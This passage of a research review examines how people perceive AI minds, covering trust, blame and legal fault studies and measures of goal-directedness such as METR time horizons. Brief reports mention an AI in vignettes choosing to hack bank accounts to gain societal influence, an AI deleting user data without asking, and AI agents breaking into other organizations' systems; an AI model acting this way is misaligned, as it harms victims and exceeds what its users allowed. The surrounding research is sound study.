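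This is the best evidence that the 2007 division carries over to how people treat machines, because the researchers decided what participants read about each bot. But participants who read that a robot can feel pain just before deciding how generous to be can easily guess what the researchers expect. Oudah and colleagues also preregistered the two earlier studies but not this one. The sentence about agency combines planning and self-control, which might affect trust differently. A partner who plans well could plan to keep the money, whereas self-control seems a better reason to expect a fair return.

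The amounts people gave suggest that they took the bots seriously as partners. In the study with six faces, people gave the more humanlike bots over 20% of their money in the Dictator Game, about as much as people give other humans. In the Trust Game, they passed every bot except the uncanny one more than half of their money, which is more than people usually entrust to a human. Oudah and colleagues link this higher trust to betrayal aversion, meaning that people dislike being cheated by a person more than losing the same money to a machine.

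### Taking ChatGPT's advice

The Trust Game tests trust in a partner's fairness, but people who ask a language model a question mostly need to know whether its answer is right. The 2024 ChatGPT survey by Colombatto and colleagues included a test of trust in the model's answers. The 410 participants answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what they believed was ChatGPT's choice and could switch to it.

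The advice really came from people who had taken the quiz earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy. It was right 62.5% of the time, about as often as the participants' own first answers (62.7%). The advice differed from the participant's first answer on 39% of questions, and participants then switched 58% of the time.

People who rated ChatGPT higher on the ten intelligence items, such as knowing, remembering and reasoning, switched more often. Among people who saw almost no feeling in ChatGPT, a rating 40 points higher went with switching about 12 percentage points more often (regression coefficient .31). People who attributed more emotion to ChatGPT switched less often, but this link was weaker (p = .042).

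The coefficient for experience, −1.04, looks larger than the one for intelligence, but the model also includes an interaction, so the effect of each rating can depend on the other. If the ratings entered the model on their original scale, −1.04 is the slope for someone who rated ChatGPT's intelligence at zero. For someone who gave it the average intelligence rating of 59.4, the slope is about −1.04 + .01 × 59.4, or −.45. Because .01 is rounded, that slope could be anywhere from about −.74 to −.15. The interaction was not statistically significant (p = .17), so the size of the experience effect is uncertain.

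Ratings of consciousness had almost no relationship with switching (r = −.10), and the Bayesian analysis gave strong evidence against a positive relationship. But people who rated ChatGPT as more conscious reported trusting it more in general (r = .25). A survey that asked only about trust could have led researchers to conclude wrongly that seeing consciousness in ChatGPT made these participants rely on it more.

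Colombatto and colleagues measured people's beliefs but did not change them, so other differences between people could explain these results. Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika rated ChatGPT as more conscious and took less of its advice, while frequent users of digital assistants such as Siri took more of its advice. The experience rating may therefore partly reflect what kind of AI a person uses.

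The ratings also did not reflect the quality of the advice. People who received more accurate advice did not rate ChatGPT as noticeably more intelligent (r = .05) or switch more often (r = .06). The advice came from one of ten earlier participants, so its accuracy may not have varied enough for people to notice in 40 questions. Population quizzes also call for knowledge, and the researchers suggest that seeing emotions in a model may matter more when the advice is about relationships or mental health.

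### When a robot says sorry

Seeing feelings in a machine can sometimes help trust. Esterwood and Robert (2023), in *The theory of mind and human–robot trust repair*, had 400 people work with a robot in a virtual warehouse. The robot fetched ten boxes, and the participant checked the serial numbers. In most versions it brought the wrong box three times. After each mistake it apologized, denied the error, promised to do better or stayed silent, depending on the participant's group. Participants rated the robot's agency and experience before starting, and their trust in it before and after each mistake.

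Apologies helped trust more among people who thought the robot could feel. The slope relating experience ratings to the change in trust was .44 for apologies and .32 for denials. It was .15 for silence and about zero for promises, neither reliably different from zero. Only the apology slope was significantly steeper than the silence slope (p = .025), so the evidence about denials is weaker. Agency ratings made no detectable difference to how well any of the strategies worked.

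Esterwood and Robert think an apology seems sincere only if the robot can feel sorry. This fits the apology result well, but a robot that denies its mistake isn't expressing any feeling. The researchers randomly assigned the robot's response but only measured what people believed about its mind, so the study shows that apologies work differently for different people. It leaves open whether persuading someone that a robot has feelings would make its apologies work better.

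Trust is therefore related to perceived experience as well as perceived agency. Higher experience ratings went with lower trust in ChatGPT's answers, higher trust in a robot that had apologized, and no clear change in trust with money.

### Choosing to hack a bank

The closest counterpart to the 2007 punishment question is whether people blame a machine that causes harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested this with short stories in which an AI hacks bank accounts. They varied how much the AI decided for itself. In the low-agency story, a user tells it to make money by hacking accounts. In the medium-agency story, the user only asks it to make money, and the AI chooses hacking. In the high-agency story, the AI also sets the goal of making money, which it wants in order to gain influence over society.

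About 160 people each read one story. They rated how much the AI and the user each caused the losses and how much each was to blame. Each rating had its own scale from 0 to 100, so people could blame the AI more without blaming the user less.

| Who decides | AI as cause | User as cause | Blame for AI | Blame for user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User sets goal and means | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
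| User sets goal, AI chooses means | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI sets goal and means | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

People blamed the AI 26 points more when it chose the hacking itself, although it did the same thing to the same accounts. Their ratings did not rise further when it also chose the goal. People seem to have responded to who chose the crime, which changes only between the first two rows.

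The user's behavior also differs between those rows. The user orders a crime in the low-agency story but asks for something innocent in the other, so we can learn little about AI from the fall in the user's blame from 86.7 to 49.7. The rise in the AI's blame could also partly reflect the contrast with a guilty or innocent user.

Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. When the hacker was only following orders, a human hacker received a blame rating of 87.1 and an AI hacker 47.5, a gap of about 40 points. When the hacker chose the method, the ratings were 93.9 and 73.8, a gap of about 20 points. People excused the AI less when it chose the method, but they still blamed it less than a human who did the same thing. The human and AI versions used separately recruited groups, so these gaps are less certain than the differences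 within the table.

Another version split the AI into a language model, which interpreted the request and planned the steps, and a tool that carried them out. When the user had asked only for money, people blamed the tool (79.3) significantly more than the model (69.9). If rated agency in the 2007 sense drove blame, people should have blamed the model, which did the planning, at least as much as the tool. Carro and Lagnado explain the difference by the tool's closeness to the harm. Closeness also makes people see the later of two humans in a chain as the greater cause. Adding a developer who had skipped or ignored safety tests lowered people's ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI.

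The experiments show that a description of what an AI decided affects blame. The participants did not rate the AI's mind, so the claim that the description worked by raising perceived agency is an inference.

### Mock jurors and the AI they use at home

Nguyen and colleagues collected mind ratings and found that the ratings hardly predicted blame. Their 199 American participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, acted as jurors in two of four invented lawsuits over harm that involved generative AI. They learned a simplified legal test of fault, then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, its user and the AI itself.

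Of the 190 people who passed the attention checks in both cases they judged, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one. How often people faulted the AI depended heavily on the case. They gave it some fault in about 40% of judgments when it leaked a novelist's manuscript, 37% when it deleted a shopkeeper's data without asking, 16% when a fake recording of a woman's voice was used in a kidnapping scam, and 10% when a man ignored its warning to see a doctor before dieting.

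For the mind ratings, participants answered four questions at the end about the generative AI in their own lives, covering planning, self-control, pain and pleasure. The paper does not report the averages.

The fault people assigned to the AI correlated at .12 with rated agency and .11 with rated experience, and both 95% intervals include zero. Unreliable answers can hide a relationship, and the agency score had a reliability of only .60. The usual correction, dividing the correlation by the square root of the reliability, raises .12 to about .15 and the upper end of its interval from .25 to about .32. Even so, the relationship would be modest at best, and no stronger for agency than for experience.

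This is weaker evidence against the 2007 pattern than it seems, because the ratings and the fault judgments concern different machines. Someone who thinks ChatGPT plans badly could still believe that the AI in the story chose to delete the files. Several participants explained their verdicts by how independently that AI acted. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting important data without checking first, while another reasoned that it could do this only if its deployer's settings allowed it. The legal training may also have led people to judge by carelessness and foreseeable harm rather than by their general views about AI minds.

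Nguyen and colleagues next told participants that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim or the user ended up with some of its share. Much of this came from scaling up everyone's shares. For example, if a juror first assigns 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, removing the AI and keeping the same proportions raises the other shares to about 12%, 47% and 41%. In 26 of 95 judgments (27%), the victim or user took on more than this scaling would explain.

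Other studies conflict on whether a perceived mind raises blame. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, reports a correlational study and two experiments in which people who saw a humanlike mind in an AI were more likely to blame it for moral violations. The experiments support a link between perceived mind and blame, but they concern a humanlike mind in general rather than agency specifically.

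*Anthropomorphism-based causal and responsibility attributions to robots* reports almost the reverse of the 2007 pattern. Participants played a repeated game for money against a human, a robot or a computer, then judged whose decisions had caused a disappointingly small reward. Those who rated the robot higher on agency after the game saw it as less of a cause, while those who rated it higher on experience held it more responsible. Neither link appeared for the computer. These are correlations, and the bad result may have shaped the ratings, since a robot that plays badly can look both less capable and more to blame.

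### Moral concern, and where the 2007 pattern holds

There is less evidence on protecting machines from harm. In the survey by Ladak and colleagues, the machines with the highest and lowest experience ratings, Jennie and the Roomba, were also highest and lowest in moral patiency. This match does not show which comes first. *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it* argues that helping a robot leads people to see a mind in it, and the experiments on harming robots found that cruelty raises ratings of pain. In the experiments in *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, people saw more emotional experience in a robot when it gained social value. People might therefore protect a companion robot because they value its company, and believe that it feels because they are attached to it.

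The Dictator Game result is the main evidence that believing a machine can feel changes how people treat it. But the game measures generosity, which is related to, but distinct from, protecting the machine from harm.

| What people did | What researchers did with beliefs about the machine | Did it follow the dimension that the 2007 pattern suggests? |
|---|---|---|
| Gave money to a bot | Changed them by description | Yes, experience |
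| Entrusted money to a bot | Changed them by description | Yes, agency |
| Took ChatGPT's advice | Measured them | Partly: more with intelligence, less with experience |
| Regained trust after a robot's apology | Measured them | No, experience mattered and agency did not |
| Blamed an AI for hacking | Changed who chose the crime, without measuring ratings | Partly: a rise, then no further change |
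| Assigned legal fault to an AI | Measured them, for other AI systems | No detectable link with either |
| Blamed a robot for a low reward | Measured them | No, close to the reverse |

The 2007 survey did not cover trust, so its pattern only suggests what to expect in those rows. It did cover responsibility, but the evidence from machines on that is mixed, probably in part because the 2007 agency score included morality, whereas the mock jurors rated only planning and self-control. People can think a machine plans well without thinking it knows it is doing wrong. The ratings of the game-playing program Cicero fit this explanation, since they were high for a machine on agency but low on moral agency.

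The agency ratings that different people give the same kind of software differ much less than the ratings they give a corpse and an adult, so the details of what the software did can easily affect people's judgments more than the ratings do.

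## Does perceived agency track what a system can actually pursue?

Agency ratings track the ability to pursue goals if people rate some systems higher because those systems are better at it. Higher ratings for more capable systems don't establish this on their own, because a capable system may also have a fluent voice or a humanlike face, either of which can raise ratings regardless of capability.

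Researchers could test whether perceived agency tracks capability in three ways. A cross-system test compares many systems at one time to see whether the more capable ones get higher ratings. A test over time checks whether ratings rise as systems improve from year to year. A swap test checks whether ratings change when a system's internal workings are replaced with better or worse ones while its name, appearance and manner stay the same. The swap test is the hardest to run, but it is the only one of the three that isolates capability. Systems that differ in ability usually differ in looks and reputation too, and surveys from different years usually differ in their samples and questions.

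All of these tests need a measure, independent of the raters, of how well a system pursues goals. Computer scientists have proposed several.

### Agent or device?

An early proposal, *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), builds on Daniel Dennett's idea that people explain some things mechanically and others by their beliefs and goals, depending on which explanation works better. Physics is the simpler account of a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would still leave its parabolic path unexplained. For a program that plays Go, "it wants to win" is far simpler than a list of its numerical settings, even if the program only reacts to the current board. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple.

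Orseau and colleagues turned this idea into a calculation. A "device" follows a rule that says how to react in each situation, and an "agent" has a goal and usually takes one of the best available actions towards it. The calculation starts from even odds between the two and then looks at how probable each makes the observed behaviour:

probability that the system is an agent = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same for devices.

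The test used a triangle that moves around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent has one of the balloons as its goal. Each possible device chooses a move based on what is in front of it (six possibilities) and its own last move (four). That makes 24 situations with four moves each, or about 280 trillion possible rules. The table gives the results for several paths. The two middle columns are penalties (the negative natural logarithm of the probability), so the lower one marks the better explanation. The last column is calculated from the difference between them.

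| What the triangle does | Penalty as a device | Penalty as an agent | Probability of being an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost 0 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | .999 |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Almost 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | .08 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another, if agents may change goals | 64.49 | 30.30 | Almost 1 |
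| The same path, if agents may not change goals | 64.49 | 92.14 | Almost 0 |

For the magenta balloon, the penalties differ by 6.85, so the agent explanation makes the path about 940 (e^6.85) times more probable. The slow route to the blue balloon still counts as goal-directed, because a rule that only reacts to walls would hardly ever get there. The last two rows describe the same path, but the verdict changes depending on which kinds of agent the observer considers.

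Orseau and colleagues end by saying that it would be informative to find out how well their measure matches human judgements. That is a narrower version of this section's question.

### How much a goal helps prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) also start from Dennett, but they treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. On their account, a system is goal-directed to the extent that assuming it has a particular goal helps to predict what it does.

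Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. The calculation begins with a goal, written as a score of +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. It then builds a family of imaginary mice that pursue this goal with every possible level of skill and are otherwise as random as possible, so that the model assumes nothing extra. Finally, it finds the imaginary mouse that best predicts the real one and measures how much better it predicts than a random guess:

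goal-directedness = maximum over m of the average of [log m(action) − log(1/n)]

Here m(action) is the probability that an imaginary mouse m gives to the action the real mouse takes, n is the number of available actions, and the average is over the real mouse's behaviour. If there are several decisions, we add the terms in the brackets.

Suppose the real mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The imaginary mouse that best predicts it also does so 80% of the time, and its average log probability is .8 × ln(.8) + .2 × ln(.2) = −.50. A coin flip gives ln(.5) = −.69, so the real mouse scores −.50 − (−.69) = .19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores .69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that *avoids* the cheese 80% of the time also scores .19, since avoidance is just as predictable. MacDermott and colleagues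 note that anyone who dislikes this can make such scores negative.

The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a long task can provide much more evidence of a goal than a short one. Easy goals provide little evidence. In a test on a grid with a cliff, an optimal player's score fell as the researchers enlarged the target area, because more ways of moving would have reached it. Similarly, a correct answer to a simple question should give a person only weak evidence that a chatbot can pursue anything.

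The measure is hard to apply to a system like ChatGPT. Someone has to choose which outcomes might be goals, and a poor choice can make the score meaningless. For example, a language model is trivially goal-directed towards producing the text it produces. Computing the score also requires running the system, or a stand-in, in its environment. MacDermott and colleagues, whose own experiments used a grid of 40 squares, warn that this may be infeasible for large problems.

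### Having an ability and using it

Some failures to reach a goal come from inability and others from lack of effort. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separated the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all of its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of abilities − random result)

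A score of 1 means that the model uses everything it has, and 0 means that it does no better than chance.

In a made-up case, two models have to build the tallest tower they can from two of several blocks. They can measure each block as often as they like, but every measurement is slightly off. Picking blocks at random gives 15 cm on average. Model A is good at measuring and could reach 17 cm by measuring each block repeatedly, but it measures each block once and reaches 16 cm, so it scores (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = .5. Model B measures badly even with repeated measurements, so the best it can reach is 15.8 cm. It reaches 15.8 cm and scores 1, although its tower is shorter than Model A's.

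It is difficult to work out how well a model would perform if it fully used its abilities. Everitt and colleagues estimated this performance by testing each ability separately, for instance by asking a model only to estimate a block's height, and then using the results to simulate the whole task. They ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic on four block-building tasks in March and April 2025.

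Most of the models scored below 1 on at least some tasks. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating heights was only the first step of a task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block only once, even after noting that it should probably take multiple measurements. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified set of towers, but did no better than the others when they also had to plan the towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but did not bring out its full ability.

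The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something stable about each model. However, the result only covers tasks involving blocks. The researchers also left out models that reason at length before answering, because these often invented the environment's replies. The eight models they tested are now well behind the best ones.

Survey questions don't separate having an ability from using it. Ladak and colleagues asked about ability, using the question of to what extent an entity "can" make plans and work towards goals, but people mostly see what a system does. Someone who watches Model A stop after one measurement may well conclude that it can't measure.

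### Is there any fact to track?

If goal-directedness exists only in the observer's description, there may be nothing for ratings to track. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively, and that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system.

Several of their arguments use the example of the mouse. If it runs to the cheese, its goal may be that piece of cheese, any cheese, dairy protein or relief from hunger. Each of these goals would produce the same run, and no list of further questions can establish which one the mouse has. The formulas also assume that other agents don't react to the mouse. If two mice compete for the cheese, each has to guess what the other will do, which depends on what the other guesses in turn. The calculation soon becomes impractical.

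They argue that looking inside the system doesn't make the idea work either, because different internal arrangements can serve the same goal. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. A classifier trained to identify a network's task from its weights did no better than chance.

Not all of the objections succeed. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a mouse in a grid without cheese, where every strategy is equally good, and conclude that MacDermott and colleagues' definition makes any agent goal-directed towards things it can't influence. But the definition's formula gives that mouse a score of zero, because assuming a goal predicts its moves no better than chance. The mouse also scores zero if the grid contains a black hole that swallows it whichever way it goes.

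The classifier experiment is also weaker than it looks. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied what a model represented about its task by examining its internal activity as it worked, not its fixed weights. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, navigate a grid. From its activity, the researchers could decode a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, along with some of its planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this decoded information.

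The model's behaviour alone would have given a less complete picture. When the grid had a locked door, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An observer who saw only those moves might think the model wanted the key.

Still, as the cheese example shows, several descriptions of a goal can fit the same behaviour. The triangle that changed balloons shows that choosing a different description can reverse the conclusion.

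The best reply is that a measurement can depend on a framework without depending on anybody's opinion. A train's speed depends on what we measure it against, but once we choose the ground, everyone with a good instrument gets the same answer. Likewise, once researchers fix a goal, an environment and a standard of success, whether a system reaches the goal is a matter of fact. Rajcic and Søgaard are "amenable" to using such measures as practical heuristics if researchers state their assumptions and apply the measures only where they fit.

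To study whether ratings track what systems can pursue, researchers need only choose a standard, preferably several, before seeing the ratings. If systems keep roughly the same order under different reasonable standards, as the eight models did across the block tasks, the ratings can be compared with that order. If the order changes with every standard, the question has no answer for those systems.

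### Comparing systems

A direct answer would require measuring both rated agency and capability in the same systems. The main surveys of machines, by Ladak and colleagues, Jacobs and colleagues, and Banks and Li, collected ratings without testing the machines. The researchers who measured goal-directedness didn't ask the public about the systems they tested. A less well-known study may have done both, but for now the comparison has to be indirect.

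The survey by Ladak and colleagues covered 14 machines, but its agency ratings are hard to compare with the machines' abilities because no common test exists for a vacuum cleaner, a car and a program that plays chess. The order of the ratings makes some sense, since AgentGPT ranked above ChatGPT and the game-playing programs Cicero and AlphaZero were near the top. But Sophia, a humanoid robot best known for its face and conversation, scored about as high as Cicero and AlphaZero, and the descriptions that respondents read may have shaped the order.

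It also isn't obvious which of AlphaZero, a Roomba and ChatGPT has the most goal-directed capability. Carro and Lagnado borrow an account of AI agents in which the components are autonomy, efficacy, generality and goal complexity. AlphaZero is extremely effective at three board games but can do nothing else. A Roomba needs little supervision but has a very simple goal. ChatGPT can attempt a huge range of tasks. The ranking depends on how much each component counts.

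Language models would make a fairer comparison, because many of them can attempt the same tasks. Ladak and colleagues included only one language-model chatbot, ChatGPT, and left out Claude and Gemini because they were too similar to it in purpose. That was sensible for a survey of different kinds of AI, but it excluded systems that have capability scores.

### Three years of time horizons

METR, a research organization that tests AI systems on long tasks, publishes the best-known measure of their improvement. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to how long a task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. A system with a one-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person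 an hour, though the system itself may take more or less time.

In its January 2026 report *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) at 3.5 minutes and that of GPT-5 (August 2025) at 214 minutes. In May 2026 it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, at 16 hours or more. Sixteen hours is about 270 times GPT-4's horizon, or roughly eight doublings in three years.

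METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the last figure is a lower bound. In March 2026, METR corrected its method in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. That could reduce GPT-5's horizon to about 170 minutes, a small change compared with a 270-fold rise. METR says its June 2026 figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are not robust, so they don't reliably extend the series.

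A time horizon also measures performance, which depends on both having an ability and using it, and it covers tasks with clear success criteria. It is a reasonable proxy for goal-directed capability in software work, but a weaker one elsewhere.

The table sets METR's figures beside survey ratings of how well AI thinks or acts, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Period | METR's 50% time horizon | Rated thinking or agency |
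|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 | – | .57 (current AIs, AIMS survey) |
| 2023 | 3.5 minutes (GPT-4) | .60 (current AIs, AIMS survey) |
| July–August 2024 | – | .59 (ChatGPT, Colombatto and colleagues) |
| August 2025 | 214 minutes (GPT-5) | – |
| First half of 2026 | At least 16 hours (early Claude Mythos Preview) | .54 (AI in general, Banks and Li, published 2026) |

Ratings of perceived agency look flat even as AI systems can complete longer tasks, but the table isn't enough to show that people haven't noticed the progress.

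One problem is that at least half of the eight doublings came after the last survey in the table with a known date. METR put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from February 2025, at 60 minutes, and going from 60 to 960 minutes takes four doublings. The 2026 figure comes from only 46 people, so it is weak evidence.

The surveys also asked different questions, which probably explains much of the gap of more than 20 points between ChatGPT's scores in the surveys by Colombatto and colleagues and by Ladak and colleagues.

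It is also unclear how large a rise to expect, because ratings have a maximum, unlike time horizons. If people added three points for each doubling of the time horizon, ratings would have risen by about 24 points since GPT-4. A rise of that size would be striking if one survey were repeated with the same questions, but the two surveys of ChatGPT differ by about that much. The table makes an enormous rise before 2025 unlikely, but it is compatible with a moderate rise or none.

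AIMS, the only repeated survey in the table, provides the best evidence of slow change, but many of its respondents had little basis for their ratings. Only about half of US adults had reported using generative AI chatbots even by June 2026, according to a figure cited in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). Most of them presumably used chatbots to ask questions or write text, which reveals little about whether a system can finish a day's work in software.

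### One robot, two controllers

*Can People Distinguish Human and AI Agency in Humanoid Teleoperation?* (Li, Dendo and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a swap test, since viewers saw a robot with the same body, face and cloned voice while its controller changed. The researchers put a screen with an animated face on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot. In some clips, a person in another room spoke through the robot and moved its face and upper body. In others, a set of AI models produced the speech, facial expressions and gestures.

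Fifty people recruited through Prolific watched eight clips of about 5 to 40 seconds each and rated who was in control on a scale from −10 (AI) to 10 (human). Their average ratings for the two controllers differed by only .34 points, with a 90% confidence interval from −.98 to 1.67.

A small difference can mean that a study was too small to detect a larger one, so Li and colleagues ran an equivalence test to check whether the data rule out a difference big enough to matter. They set the limit at 2 points in either direction, a tenth of the scale. The whole interval lies inside those limits, so the test supports practical equivalence (p = .021). It would not have done so with a limit of 1 point, because the interval extends to 1.67. The average could also be near zero if most viewers judged some clips correctly and misjudged others by about as much.

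When viewers explained their ratings, they mentioned cues that do not concern goals: how natural the robot seemed, the timing of its replies and movements, and whether its speech, face and gestures matched. They tended to attribute rigid timing and repetitive movement to AI.

The study asked who was in control, not how much agency the robot had, so it doesn't show that people would rate the two versions equally for planning. It does show how little a short clip reveals about what a system can do. The human operator could have planned a holiday or run a business, and the AI models almost certainly couldn't have done so through that robot. The 40-second conversation didn't require either task, so a rating based on it would have no way to reflect that difference.

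### Partial versions of the swap test

Other experiments changed something close to capability, but none changed capability alone. Carro and Lagnado varied how much an AI in a story decides for itself, and say they did not vary its efficacy, its generality or the complexity of its goals. Their results therefore concern autonomy, since an AI that chooses to hack a bank may be no better at hacking than one that a user orders to do it.

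In a study cited by Ladak and colleagues, Jacobs and colleagues found that people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after reading three short prompts and its replies. ChatGPT's abilities had not changed, so the ratings rose because of what people had seen. The replies may have made the ratings more accurate if people had previously underestimated ChatGPT. But the rise in experience ratings counts against this simple explanation, since three replies are hardly evidence that ChatGPT can feel.

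The quiz by Colombatto and colleagues came closest to a swap test, because it varied the quality of the advice attributed to ChatGPT but kept the name and presentation the same. Better advice did not noticeably raise ratings of intelligence, but the differences in quality may have been too small for participants to notice.

*Perceived AGI* (Cochinescu, 2026) proposes reversing the swap test by keeping the underlying model the same and changing its manner. One version might start conversations, admit doubt, develop a consistent voice and show a lasting preference for a particular user, while the other only answers. Cochinescu predicts that people will see more mind in the first version even when the two perform equally well on tasks. The paper reports no participant data, and it acknowledges an earlier study in which virtual-world characters were not more believable when they acted on their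 own initiative.

### Why we should expect a mismatch

Agency ratings could track goal pursuit badly even if people judged machines perfectly, because only one of the seven agency items from 2007 mentions goals. If a machine's planning rating rose from 2 to 6 on a scale from 1 to 7 and its other ratings stayed the same, the average of the seven items would rise by 4/7, or about 0.57 points. Planning would have about the same influence under the 2007 scoring.

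The short version of the scale averages a rating of planning and a rating of self-control, which might move in opposite directions. Nguyen and colleagues mention that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organizations' computer systems in 2026. Someone who reads about this might reasonably raise her rating of the agents' ability to work towards a goal and lower her rating of their self-control. If the first goes from 40 to 70 and the second from 30 to 10, the average rises only from 35 to 40.

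People may also judge a machine against their current expectations of machines. Someone impressed in 2023 by a chatbot that could write a decent essay may later take that ability for granted and give a far better system the same rating. The surveys don't show how common this is, but it could flatten the ratings even if everyone noticed the progress. Including fixed comparison targets, such as a cat and a toddler, would help because people don't expect them to improve between surveys.

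A well-informed person who thinks planning requires conscious thought could rate even the most capable system near the bottom, so a low score is not necessarily a mistake.

### What data would settle it

Every study should score the question about planning and goals separately, and ideally split it in two, since a system may be able to make a plan without being able to work towards a goal, or the reverse. Researchers should also ask people directly what they expect the system to accomplish, for example whether it could complete a task that takes a skilled person a day. Those answers can be right or wrong, and comparing them with the ratings would show whether people misjudge the system or merely use the word "plan" in a demanding sense.

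A cross-system test could use language models with known time horizons or goal-directedness scores. Participants would work with each model through the same plain interface, without seeing its name, and then rate its agency. Eight models would be too few, because even with a correlation of .7 between rating and capability, the 95% interval would run from about zero to .94. With 20 models it would run from .37 to .87, which would at least exclude zero.

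Testing whether perceived agency tracks what a system can pursue over time requires asking the same questions about the same targets, in the same kind of sample, every year. ChatGPT is a convenient target because its name has stayed the same while OpenAI has replaced the models behind it. Colombatto and colleagues have published a baseline from 2024, so repeating their 20 questions would be cheap. The repeat would also need to record how much people use AI and for what, to separate the effects of changes in the software from those of changes in its audience.

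The most convincing study would be a swap test with real tasks. Participants would be randomly assigned to a strong or a weak model and give it a job with several steps, such as organizing a trip under a budget. The assistant's name, voice and speed would stay the same, and separate software could rewrite both models' messages in the same style. Half of each group could get the warmer manner that Cochinescu describes, to show whether planning ratings respond more to success or to style.

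The job has to be hard enough for the models to perform differently. If both can book a hotel, participants have no reason to rate them differently. But a task that takes a person 16 hours won't fit into an online survey, so participants could instead receive a record of the project and check the result themselves. The record would have to leave out any statement about the system's capabilities, since people who read that a computer can plan will say that it can.

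A much simpler experiment could use the triangle and the balloons. The triangle looks the same on every path, so its appearance can't explain differences in the ratings, and the calculation by Orseau and colleagues already gives each path a probability of coming from an agent. Researchers could show people the paths and ask how well the triangle can work towards a goal. If the ratings matched the calculation on the circling, direct and random paths, that would show that people can read goal pursuit from behaviour when nothing else distracts them. The path on which the triangle switches balloons halfway would be the most interesting, because the calculation's result reverses depending on whether agents are allowed to change goals.
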